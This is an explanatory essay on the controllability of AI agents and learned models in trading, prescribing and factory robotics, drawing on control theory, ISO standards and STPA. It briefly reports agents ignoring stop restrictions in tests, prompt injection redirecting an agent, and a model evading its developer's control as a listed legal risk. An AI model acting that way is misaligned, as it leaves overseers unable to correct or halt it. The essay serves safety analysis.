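# Controllability of AI-Driven Software in Finance, Healthcare and Manufacturing

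## Software that acts and the sectors that use it

AI-driven software uses a learned model to choose, or help choose, actions that take effect outside the program. A learned model is a mathematical function that an algorithm has fitted to examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The controllability of AI-driven software is the degree to which people, or systems independent of the software, can see what it is doing and limit, redirect or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. Engineers have sought the same control over boilers, aircraft and power stations for generations.

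Finance, healthcare and manufacturing already use such software. The US broker Robinhood has opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who type an instruction in plain English and leave the agent to place the trades (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). In Utah, software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments under a one-year pilot (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In a project that Gasgoo describes as a proof of concept, humanoid robots running Google DeepMind models have sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate (*Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

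### Informing and acting

Errors can be harder to correct when software acts on its output than when it only shows that output to a person. If a credit-scoring model confuses two applicants with the same name, a clerk can open the file, see that the ages do not match and ignore the score. When a trading program sends a buy order to an exchange, the exchange may match it with a seller in well under a second, and the firm then owns the shares even if the calculation behind the order was wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but software with access to a financial account or a clinical workflow can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

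The line between informing and acting blurs easily in practice. A clerk who approves hundreds of scores a day and overrules none of them adds little but delay. In another Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic that handles renewals of existing prescriptions could go from informing to acting with hardly a change to its code. Some three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Under the design described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note on the pilot, the program can send renewals straight to the patient's pharmacy after that review phase.

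### The control loop

Software that acts usually acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it measures next. Engineers call this a control loop, and a thermostat is the standard simple example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and its rule is to switch the heating on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. It senses a temperature of 18.9, decides to switch the heating on, and acts by closing a relay, which fires the boiler. A few minutes later it observes the result, a reading of 19.2, and the loop repeats until the room passes 20.5.

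The loop handles events that nobody programmed into it. If a child opens a window, the temperature drops and the heating comes on. It can also fail when every part is working. If the thermometer hangs over a radiator, the heating will switch off while the house is still cold. But anyone can read the rule and work out what the thermostat will do at any temperature.

A learned model could replace the rule. Its inputs might be the indoor and outdoor temperature, the time of day and readings from a motion sensor in the hallway, and engineers might train it on two winters of records from a few thousand homes. The thermometer, relay and boiler would stay the same.

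The model's behaviour now comes from the data. Engineers chose the records and a goal, such as comfort at the lowest bill, and a training algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs scored well. In most of the homes in those records, a silent hallway meant that everyone had gone out, so the trained model lets the house cool when the hallway is silent, even if a bedridden tenant is at home. No programmer wrote a rule to turn off an ill person's heating, so no reviewer could remove it.

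Reading the code doesn't reveal that behaviour either, because the code is mostly multiplication and addition, and what the model does depends on the values of its parameters. A small model may have thousands of parameters and a large language model many billions. Engineers can run the model on test cases, and researchers can probe its internals, but neither method gives an answer as complete as the two numbers 19.5 and 20.5 did.

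Conditions may also differ from those in training. If the model was trained on two winters that never fell below minus 10 and the next one reaches minus 25, it still outputs a heating level, but the output doesn't show whether that level is sensible. Designers can add an estimate of uncertainty, though that estimate is usually based on the same two winters.

### Agents, authority and fallback

An agent is AI-driven software that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Syed and colleagues give a working definition for agents built on language models. Such an agent receives a high-level goal from a person and splits it into sub-tasks. It then acts through tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Syed and colleagues add that people check on the agent far less often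 than it acts.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, divide the same cycle into observing, reasoning, acting and updating a memory that guides later rounds. This is roughly the thermostat's loop with a plan and a memory added, and both additions let a mistake affect later steps. A wrong entry in an agent's memory can misdirect every step that follows, whereas a single bad reading disrupts a thermostat's heating for only a few minutes.

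A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that specifies an operation and its details, such as buying $200 of Ford shares. A separate program, the tool executor, reads the call and carries it out. This matters for control because the executor's permissions limit which actions are possible, whatever the model writes.

A component's authority is the set of actions it is technically able to carry out, regardless of its instructions. An agent told to spend at most 200 dollars but given the password to the whole account has authority over the whole account. According to Roberts, Robinhood provides a dedicated trading account for the agent. This narrows the agent's authority, which a cautious instruction does not do. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports a warning from FINRA,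 the self-regulatory body for US brokers, that trading agents can act beyond their authority. The warning uses "authority" more loosely to mean what the customer permitted, which can be less than what the software is able to do.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm swinging at full speed with a worker inside its reach. Engineers can still act on the hazard before the worker is injured. Hazards can arise even when every component works. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that covers functions that work as built but are inadequate for the situation, as well as gaps in the design specification. The bedridden tenant's cold bedroom is a hazard of this kind.

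A safe state is a condition in which the system and whatever it acts on can remain for a stated time without serious harm. The stated time matters because it depends on the circumstances. Turning the heating off is safe for a house for weeks in May, but in a hard frost it is safe only for the hours until the pipes freeze. A fallback is a simpler, better understood controller or procedure that takes over when the AI component is no longer allowed to act. For the learned thermostat, the old two-number rule could be the fallback.

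In Al-Refai and colleagues' summary of the standard, designers define the conditions the system is meant for, detect when it has left them, and then trigger the fallback. For the thermostat, detection could start with comparing the outdoor temperature with that of the coldest day in the records. No comparison this simple exists for a camera on a factory robot, because one relevant difference between two images can be hidden among thousands of irrelevant ones.

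### Three kinds of AI-driven software

A fixed learned model in a narrow loop takes a fixed set of inputs, chooses from a fixed set of outputs, and keeps the same parameters after release. Models that block suspicious card payments or reject scratched parts on a conveyor using camera images can work this way. Tests on such a model keep much of their value because engineers tested the same model that is now running. Real-world conditions can still drift from the training data, as they do when fraudsters change their methods.

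A model that keeps learning adjusts its parameters during use. A trading program, for example, might revise how it splits up large orders based on the prices it got last week. This lets the model follow drift in the data, but it also means that last month's test report describes an earlier version of the model, and that the software's own actions shape the data it learns from. If a lending model stops approving people from one district, it gets no new repayment data that could show whether those refusals were mistaken. A firm can avoid some of these problems by retraining offline and testing each version before release, but it is then running a series of fixed models.

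A general-purpose language model acting through tools often has fixed parameters too, but this offers limited reassurance, because its input can be almost any text and its output any sequence of the available tool calls, including sequences no designer foresaw. Its behaviour also changes with the instructions, documents and stored notes it receives. Syed and colleagues stress that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, so a sentence that an attacker plants in an email or a web page can redirect an agent that reads it.

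Products can combine several models. Gasgoo reports that in the Mercedes-Benz trials, one Gemini model handled the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the robot's arms and hands. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls the second a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words and outputs movements. In an example from the previous generation (Google DeepMind, 2026), a humanoid asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf walked to the table and picked up the can. Such a robot accepts open-ended input, as a language model does, but acts physically like a machine tool.

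The kind of model affects how well anyone can predict what the software will do, but the damage it can do depends on what it is authorized to do. A language model that can only draft refill requests for a doctor's signature may be quite unpredictable but fairly harmless. A small frozen model with no cap on the trading orders it sends could ruin a firm in a morning.

### How the sectors compare

Lives, livelihoods and the solvency of firms are at stake across the three sectors. Many of the people at risk did not choose the software. They include savers whose fund holds shares that a runaway trading program dumps, patients whose hospital bought the product, and workers at the next station on a production line.

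These activities also carry legal duties, most clearly in prescribing. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, that Utah officials waived those requirements, and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such waivers as temporary and not an endorsement of the product. It is doubtful that a state can permit this alone. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. The legal position of trading agents is also unsettled. Roberts writes that Robinhood does not consider hosting them to be financial advice, and it is unclear who would be liable when one goes wrong. Factory owners have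 a more familiar duty to guard dangerous machines, regardless of the software that moves them.

The sectors differ most visibly in speed. Electronic exchanges can process an order in a fraction of a millisecond. Roberts reports that by late September 2026 agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day, or an average of about 350 times a second, which is too fast for anyone to review each transaction. A robot arm can cross its workspace in under a second, while a kiln or a chemical reactor may take hours to leave its safe range. Medicine perhaps has the widest range of timescales. A ventilator fault can kill within minutes, while an unsuitable tablet that software keeps renewing may take months to cause harm.

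Syed and colleagues put healthcare in their highest risk tier, for irreversible harm, and the management of financial accounts one tier down, for harm that is significant but recoverable. These tiers are a fair default for whole sectors but a poor guide to single actions, because reversibility also varies within a sector. An acne cream that irritates the skin usually does little lasting damage. In finance, the counterparty to a completed trade will normally expect to keep it, and compensation comes too late for a firm that has already gone bankrupt. An error on a single production line can result in a badly welded bracket that the plant can scrap or the permanent loss of a worker's hand.

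It is less obvious whether stopping the software is safe. A trading firm can halt new orders quickly and often without harm, but it still holds whatever it had bought, and the prices of those holdings keep changing. If the program was halfway through offsetting one risk against another, the firm has only half of the protection it intended.

When treatment has to continue, healthcare software can be stopped safely only if a person or another system takes over, because the disease continues after the software stops. A patient with type 1 diabetes can be in danger within hours if their insulin pump shuts down, and a patient may run out of tablets if the software that renews their prescription goes offline.

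Off switches work best in factories, where many machines can brake and then stand still indefinitely. Even there, some processes need constant cooling or heat. A gripper that loses power may drop its load, and a humanoid robot that loses power while standing can fall on someone nearby.

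## What controllability means

A system with an off switch is controllable under some definitions but not others. Control theorists, standards bodies, car makers and AI researchers each define controllability to suit their own problems. They disagree most over whether the machine itself must be under control, or only the outcome.

### The rank test in control theory

Control theorists describe a system by its state, a list of n numbers that together capture its present condition. In a linear system the state x changes according to the equation

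x' = Ax + Bu

Here x' is the rate of change of the state and u is the input that an operator chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and the matrix B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, some input takes the system from one to the other in finite time. According to *Controllability, Observability, Realizability, and Stability of Dynamic Linear Systems* (2009), R. E. Kalman first proved in 1960 that the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

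*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) explains the test with a system that moves in steps, in which each new state is A times the old state plus B times the input. Starting from zero, the system can move only in the direction of B in the first step. In the second step, A multiplies the result of the first input, which adds the direction AB, and the third step adds A²B. After n steps, where n is the number of state variables, no new directions appear, because A^n is always a combination of lower powers of A. If these directions span the whole space, the operator can reach any state.

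A cart on a straight track passes the test. Its two state variables are position p and velocity v, and its input is the acceleration u that a motor supplies, so p' = v and v' = u. In matrix form, A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is the column (0, 1), so AB is the column (1, 0). B and AB point in different directions, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2. The operator can therefore bring the cart to any position at any velocity, even though the motor affects the position only by changing the velocity.

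*Control Theory* (Pellegrino, 2023) describes a system that can fail the rank test, in which two capacitors charge through separate resistors from one adjustable voltage. Suppose both circuits respond equally fast, with a time constant of 1. Then x1' = -x1 + u and x2' = -x2 + u, so B = (1, 1) and AB = (-1, -1). The second column is -1 times the first, so the rank is 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d' = -d, where d is the difference between the two voltages. This equation doesn't contain u, so no input can affect the difference. Two identical rooms on a single heating valve have the same problem. If the second circuit is half as fast, the columns become (1, 0.5) and (-1, -0.25), the rank is 2 and the system passes.

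Although this circuit fails the rank test, an operator can still empty both capacitors by setting the voltage to zero and waiting, because the difference between them shrinks to zero by itself. If the uncontrollable part grew instead, no input could stop it. The rank test is stricter than safety usually requires, because it demands that the operator be able to reach every state rather than just an acceptable one.

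In other ways the test is too weak. It puts no limit on the size of the input, so, as Pellegrino points out, it implies that an operator can reach any reachable state as quickly as they like, which is untrue of a car. Pellegrino's formula for the least-energy input shows how much more input a faster move needs. To move the cart a distance d in time T, from rest to rest, the motor must begin with an acceleration of 6d/T². Moving it one metre takes 6 metres per second squared if T is one second, but 600, about sixty times gravity, if T is a tenth of a second. The cart passes the rank test in both cases. The definition also doesn't restrict the path between states, as *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) makes explicit. An input that took a patient's blood sugar from high to normal by way of a dangerous low would satisfy it.

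A related property, observability, is whether an operator can work out the state from the available measurements. If the measurements are y = Cx, the system is observable when the stacked matrix of C, CA, ..., CA^(n-1) has rank n. The cart is observable with a position sensor, because an operator can calculate velocity from successive positions, but not with a speedometer alone, because the cart could have the same speed anywhere on the track. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* illustrates failures of controllability and observability with a simplified nuclear reactor. If the control rods could not influence the core temperature, engineers would have to add an actuator, and if the instruments did not reveal the temperature, they would have to add a sensor.

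An engineer needs A, B and C to run these tests, and nobody can write them down for an agent built on a language model. Nonlinear versions of the tests exist, but they also require known equations. For most AI-driven software, only the two underlying questions still apply, which are what an operator can tell about the system and which states the operator can move it into.

### Control points and handovers

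ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, addresses the same two questions without equations. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, so a system does not count as controlling itself. To be controllable, the system must show its state to the controller well enough for control, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

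Here, a state is a stage of operation, such as running or paused. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it, and that qualified staff be able to observe it through logs or similar means. ISO/IEC acknowledges that deep learning makes this hard, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance and unidentified states can always exist. It also classes uncertain states as unsafe. An operator who can't tell what state a learned system is in should therefore treat it as dangerous.

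An AI system can fail to work as specified without being in an unsafe state. In ISO/IEC's example, a system wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay a loan and blocks it.

The specification is most useful on transfers of control, in which one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. The transfer changes nothing else, so a nurse who takes over an automatic pump still has to choose a dose. Both the transfer and any control action that follows take time and other resources, and some of the side effects are permanent. ISO/IEC singles out material processing and manufacturing as fields where designers should consider this carefully.

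### The driver's chance to react

Car makers use the word more narrowly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, requires engineers to analyse hazards while a design is still a concept. It defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving, these people can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

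*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how the grading works. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Engineers add the three numbers. A sum of 10 means level D, which has the strictest safety requirements, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A. Suppose a steering fault could be fatal and could occur on almost any trip. If an average driver could hardly correct it, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or level D. If a firm grip on the wheel is nearly always enough to correct it, controllability might be graded C1, which would lower the sum to 8 and the level to B.

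In effect, a machine's safety requirements are less strict when the person in it can act as a safeguard, and automation removes that safeguard. From automation level 3 upwards, where the car drives and the person need not watch the road, the controllability grade generally rises to C3. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes how this affects the rest of the vehicle. Parts carried over from ordinary cars inherit stricter requirements, and the automated driving system needs enough redundancy to reach a safe state after any single fault. A broker that uses an agent in place of an employee who checked each order loses the same kind of safeguard, though no standard requires the broker to reassess the risk.

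Researchers disagree about whether controllability still applies when a vehicle has no driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the concept as potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes keeping it with two changes. Engineers would assess the vehicle's own fallback capability in place of the driver's reaction, and they would also assess how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. Neither change would make the grading fit finance, because harm in ISO 26262 means harm to people, so a trading program that bankrupted its owner would be rated S0.

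### Definitions from AI research

Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger start by assuming that no AI system is reliable. Under their notion of "Controllable AI", operators need controls that detect when a system deviates too far from its target or typical behaviour, and methods to recalibrate it or shut it down when it does. This is a sensible minimum, but the choice between "target" and "typical" matters a lot. The learned thermostat that lets a bedridden tenant's home go cold is behaving typically, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would never raise an alarm. Recalibration and shutdown may also come too late, or cause harm themselves.

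Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, write about agents built on language models. For them a system is controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when nobody is doing so. They set out five requirements:

- Authority: higher-priority control signals prevail over the user's task and the agent's plan.
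- Interruptibility: a stop comes in time and also closes off other routes to the same end, such as a different tool or a second agent.
- Runtime enforceability: the controls bind the system in use, for instance by blocking a tool call, where training only encourages good behaviour.
- Persistence: a restriction survives long tasks, new instructions and attempts to overwrite it.
- Auditability: a log lets people inspect the control decisions afterwards.

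"Authority" here means a ranking of instructions, whereas elsewhere it means what a component is technically able to do. An agent may rank its owner's instructions above everyone else's and still have far more access than the owner intended.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as something people have rather than a property of the machine. It defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. The last condition rules out events like the sunrise, which happen reliably but which nobody controls. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If parts of the system pursue their own goals, those goals must be compatible enough with the overall one. In the paper's example, a delivery company is in control if its parcels arrive on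 time, even though it doesn't steer its lorries or choose how drivers carry the parcels.

Chin and colleagues also require what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means that a regulator must have a different response for each disturbance that needs one. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a strong one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it uses, because a powerful heater doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. An off switch offers only one response, so it handles only the faults for which stopping is right. Many faults in an insulin pump or a half-finished hedge need a different response.

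On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence are losing control of their own work, even if every program involved would stop on command. Conversely, a firm might cope well with an AI tool it can't steer, provided the things it cares about don't depend on that tool.

Suppose a trading program runs overnight. It displays its positions accurately and has a working stop button, but nobody is at the desk and no alarm is set. The program meets ISO/IEC's two conditions, and it would probably do well on most of Li and colleagues' requirements, which concern how a system responds once a control signal arrives. A car engineer would give it the worst grade, because nobody can react. Chin and colleagues would ask whether the firm could still reliably stay solvent, which might depend on how much money was in the account. The first two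 definitions cover only the machine, while the last two also cover the people and equipment around it. The broader definitions are the better guide to preventing harm, because a stop button only helps if someone will press it.

### Four conditions

In this wider sense, controllability is an outside authority's ability to step in before serious harm occurs. The authority, or operator, may be a person, an organisation or an independent device. The definition has four conditions, and a system that fails any of them is uncontrollable with respect to that harm.

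The operator must be able to observe the misbehaviour. This requirement is weaker than observability in control theory, because the operator only needs to tell dangerous conditions from acceptable ones, not reconstruct the whole state. But the signals must still be accurate when the software is wrong. A trading program's own estimate of its losses is a poor alarm if the program values its holdings incorrectly, and a separate feed from the exchange or the clearing bank would be better.

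The operator must also have authority over the system, meaning the technical ability to change what it does regardless of what the AI component outputs. Revoking the permissions of the program that executes an agent's tool calls meets this condition, at least for actions that have to pass through that program, while a request in the agent's instructions does not.

Next, the intervention must leave the system in a safe state, and the transition to that state must also be safe. Different faults may call for different safe states, so the operator needs requisite variety. This condition is the easiest to overlook because "off" looks like a safe state on a diagram. For a humanoid robot in mid-stride, the safe state might be kneeling, which it can reach only with the power on.

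Finally, all of this takes time, and the time has to be short enough:

detection + decision + intervention + settling < time to harm

Detection runs from the start of the misbehaviour until a person or device recognises it. Decision then lasts until someone or something chooses a response, and intervention lasts until that response takes effect. Settling is the time the system and whatever it acts on then need to reach the safe state. In this sum, time to harm also starts with the misbehaviour, and it ends at the last moment when being in the safe state would still prevent serious damage. An engineer who ends it earlier, at the last moment when pressing the button would still help, counts the settling time twice.

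Suppose a robot arm swings the wrong way and would hit a worker after 0.9 seconds. A supervisor with a stop button might take 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.4 to decide and 0.2 to press it, and the arm needs another 0.3 to brake. The total is 1.7 seconds, which is far too long, and even brakes that stopped the arm instantly would only reduce it to 1.4. A light sensor that stops the arm automatically might need only 0.1 seconds to detect the problem, decide and intervene, for a total of 0.4 seconds with the same brakes. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is useful to find the longest delay before buying better equipment.

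The condition can fail even when harm develops slowly. An unsuitable tablet may take months to do harm, but if nobody orders a blood test, detection takes months as well. The condition must also hold when people respond slowly. If the person who can authorise a halt answers the phone within two minutes by day but within forty at night, whether the system is controllable overnight depends on the forty-minute figure.

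Controllability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the harm and the operator in question. For example, if software is spending a customer's money while the customer is asleep, the broker might be able to freeze the account. The software is then controllable by the broker, but not by the customer until they wake up.

### What controllability is not

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job. A warehouse robot that jams twice a day but always stops when someone blocks its path is unreliable and quite controllable. When a system is more reliable, operators need to control it less often, but controlling it is no easier and may be harder if they get out of practice.

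Alignment is the degree to which a system tends to act as its designers or users intend. A well-aligned system can still be outside its user's control. For example, a trading agent may follow its customer's wishes faithfully but run on a server that the customer cannot reach during a network failure. The customer then has no control over the agent until the failure ends.

People can often control a system they cannot explain. If a camera model normally rejects 2% of parts and one morning rejects 40%, a simple counter can raise the alarm and staff can go back to manual inspection before anyone understands the cause. Kieseberg and colleagues defend this position with a comparison to digestion, which science still doesn't fully understand even though most people can tell when it goes badly wrong. Their case is strong for errors that show up in the results, but weaker when the right answer is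 unknown at the time, as with a diagnosis that only an operation would confirm, because an explanation may then be the only early warning.

Accountability settles who must answer for harm. A supplier might agree to pay for every loss and keep immaculate records, yet have no way to stop its product quickly. Debates about meaningful human control often combine responsibility with influence, and Li and colleagues similarly include auditability among their requirements. Logs help people repair controls and prove that they worked, but they don't help meet the time condition unless a person or system reads them during the incident.

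### Whether alignment could replace control

Li and colleagues argue that alignment is necessary for AI safety but cannot take the place of controllability. The argument is easier to test with its premises written out:

1. Training for alignment changes what a system tends to do and does not settle what it will do in each case.
2. Some dangerous behaviour has causes outside the model's learned aims.
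3. In some uses, the failures that remain are too serious to accept.
4. A separate means of control can still work when the model misbehaves.

The first premise is true but proves little on its own, because stop buttons have failure rates too. The difference is that a stop button's failure rate is easier to measure. A technician can operate a relay ten thousand times, and the wording of an email will not affect it. A language model's error rate in tests may not hold for inputs that the testers never tried. Even a small error rate can also produce many errors in use. Roberts reports nearly 30 million transactions a day for Robinhood's agents, and at that volume one error in a million would mean about 30 errors a day.

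The second premise seems the most secure. An agent that does exactly what its owner wants will still sell the wrong shares if the price feed is faulty, or if a thief has logged in as the owner. Stretching "alignment" to cover these cases would make it mean "always acts correctly", which no training method offers.

Whether the remaining failures are acceptable depends on what the software is used for. Li and colleagues concede that flexibility may matter more than intervention in low-risk settings, and few people would want an emergency procedure for software that sorts photographs. The third premise is hard to reject where an error can kill a patient or close a firm.

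The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the least certain. If the stop signal is a sentence that the model reads, then obeying it is another learned tendency, and the supposed second safeguard can fail together with the first, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In Li and colleagues' own tests, agents often acknowledged such restrictions and carried on. The premise is much more likely to hold if the stop acts on permissions or motor power. Even then, a person or system has to notice the misbehaviour before triggering the stop.

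Controllability would still matter if better models learned to defer to their operators, as a defender of alignment might expect. Li and colleagues argue that alignment governs a system's default behaviour, while controllability matters when that default is inadequate or in dispute. Dependable deference would shorten the intervention time, but it would not correct the faulty price feed, and an owner who relies on it alone has no protection when deference fails.

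Simple arithmetic also shows that alignment and controllability cannot replace each other in high-stakes uses. If p is the chance that the software misbehaves dangerously and q is the chance that control then fails to prevent the harm, the chance of harm is p times q. Alignment lowers p, and controllability lowers q. Relying on alignment alone means accepting q = 1, which is reasonable only if p is tiny and the owner has good grounds for believing so. Relying on controllability alone is no better, because software that acts fast and goes wrong all the time soon overwhelms the people and devices that keep q low.

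### When control does harm

More control is not always safer. Li and colleagues themselves list excessive blocking, needless human intervention and new kinds of failure among the drawbacks. False alarms alone can cause serious problems. Suppose 30 of those 30 million daily transactions are dangerous, and a monitor catches all of them but also halts one in every thousand harmless transactions. It will halt about 30,000 harmless transactions, or a thousand for every dangerous one. Staff who have to review them all will soon approve everything, and some of the halts will cause losses.

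Limits can also prevent the response that a crisis requires. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between a subsystem's variety and how closely others can hold it to their goals. They connect this to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, in which tighter control in one place can mean less control elsewhere. A strict cap on the size of each trade prevents a runaway purchase, but it may also keep a firm from selling quickly enough to get out of a bad position. Exempting trades that reduce risk would help, though the firm would then depend on software to classify them correctly.

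Every override also gives access to people who might misuse it, such as a criminal with a stolen password or a manager who wants to silence an inconvenient safety warning. Kieseberg and colleagues list backdoors among the possible techniques for regaining control of a system that no longer reacts properly to its inputs, but an attacker could use a backdoor too. Li and colleagues ask who should have the authority to interrupt or override a system, but leave the question open.

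These objections affect how controls should be built, but they don't justify doing without controls in high-stakes uses. The right design depends largely on what happens when someone uses a control wrongly. If a false stop loses a few minutes of production, it makes sense to let anyone on the factory floor stop the machine but only a few people restart it. A stop control that could deprive a patient of treatment needs protection against misuse, and the operator needs to have an alternative treatment ready before using it.

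## What counts as unintended catastrophic misbehaviour

The controls an engineer needs depend on the harm. A cap on order size does not protect a worker standing beside a robot, and some bad outcomes require no new controls. Each word of "unintended catastrophic misbehaviour" helps determine which cases count.

### Unintended

Harm is unintended when nobody who owns, runs or instructs the software meant to cause it. This excludes misuse, such as a trader telling an agent to spread false rumours about a share, and sabotage, such as a dismissed engineer raising a robot's speed limit. It includes harm from software that follows a bad specification exactly. If a hospital tells scheduling software to minimise the average wait, the software may keep postponing one slow, complicated operation, which the hospital did not want.

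Harm can be unintended even when it results from recklessness. A firm that knows its software occasionally sends wrong orders and runs it anyway has accepted a risk without wanting the wrong orders.

Attacks on agents are harder to classify. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the criminal intended the harm, so it counts as sabotage rather than unintended misbehaviour. But the agent's owner often can't tell at the time whether a strange payment came from an attacker or an error. A cap on payments limits the harm in either case, so the distinction matters more to investigators and courts than to the people who set the cap.

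The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a US military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, makes much the same distinction. It defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, and also includes environmental harm from planned events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law regulating developers of the largest AI models, groups misuse with unintended misbehaviour. Its list of dangerous conduct includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, which would usually be misuse, and a model evading its developer's control.

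### Misbehaviour

Software misbehaves when it causes harm, by acting or failing to act, in a way that the people relying on it would have rejected beforehand had they understood it. No component has to be broken. In an example from Syed and colleagues, an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old", even though the search and delete commands both work correctly.

A bad result alone does not count as misbehaviour. If a trading program buys a modest number of shares on sound information and the company's only factory burns down the next day, the loss is bad luck. But if the program had put the whole account into that one company's shares because nobody had forbidden it, most owners would have objected even before the fire.

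Statistical errors are harder to classify. A model that misses one tumour in fifty, where radiologists miss one in thirty, still harms some patients, but at a rate the hospital might accept. If it turns out to miss nearly every tumour in patients with a certain implant, that is misbehaviour even though its average miss rate hasn't changed, because the hospital never agreed to that risk for those patients.

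### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such behaviour before it happens. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and list every command that each controller can send. For each command they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe in one of four ways. Software that opens and closes the cooling valve on a chemical reactor could go wrong in all four:

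- Not given: the temperature climbs and the software leaves the valve shut.
- Wrongly given: the software opens the valve while a fitter is working on the open pipe.
- Badly timed: the software opens the valve ten minutes after the reaction has begun to run away, when full cooling can no longer catch it.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the software shuts the valve when the thermometer reads normal, although the middle of the mixture is still hot, or leaves it open all night until the contents set solid and block the outlet.

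The analysts first turn each finding into a constraint, such as "the valve must open within 30 seconds of the temperature passing 90 degrees". They then ask what could break the constraint, for example a stuck valve, a badly placed thermometer or a learned model that was never trained on this mixture.

STPA also covers people's actions. By its definition, a nurse who stops an insulin pump without a replacement ready has given a wrong command, even if the nurse had good reason to distrust the pump.

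STPA needs a list of commands, which makes it harder to apply to general-purpose agents. The reactor software might have a dozen commands. There is no such list of the plans an agent with a web browser could make, so analysts would have to list the commands its tools accept, such as "send payment" and "delete file". They would still have to imagine the circumstances in which each command is dangerous.

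### Catastrophic on which scale?

MIL-STD-882E sorts hazards into four severity categories by their worst credible outcome. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause at least one lost workday or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Engineers then combine severity with probability to rate the risk. A potentially fatal fault is a high risk if it is likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, but a medium risk if it is rated "improbable", which generally means a probability below one in a million. These figures come from the 2012 text; AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the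 current version to September 2023.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes, none of them called catastrophic. Software belongs in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, whether of one person or a thousand. It belongs in class B if the worst outcome is a non-serious injury, and in class A if it could cause no injury or no unacceptable risk. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers have taken protection outside the software into account before assigning a class, so a mechanical dose limiter can lower the class.

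The California Legislature set a much higher bar. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be a "frontier model", which means that its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It must also have done one of three things:

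- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

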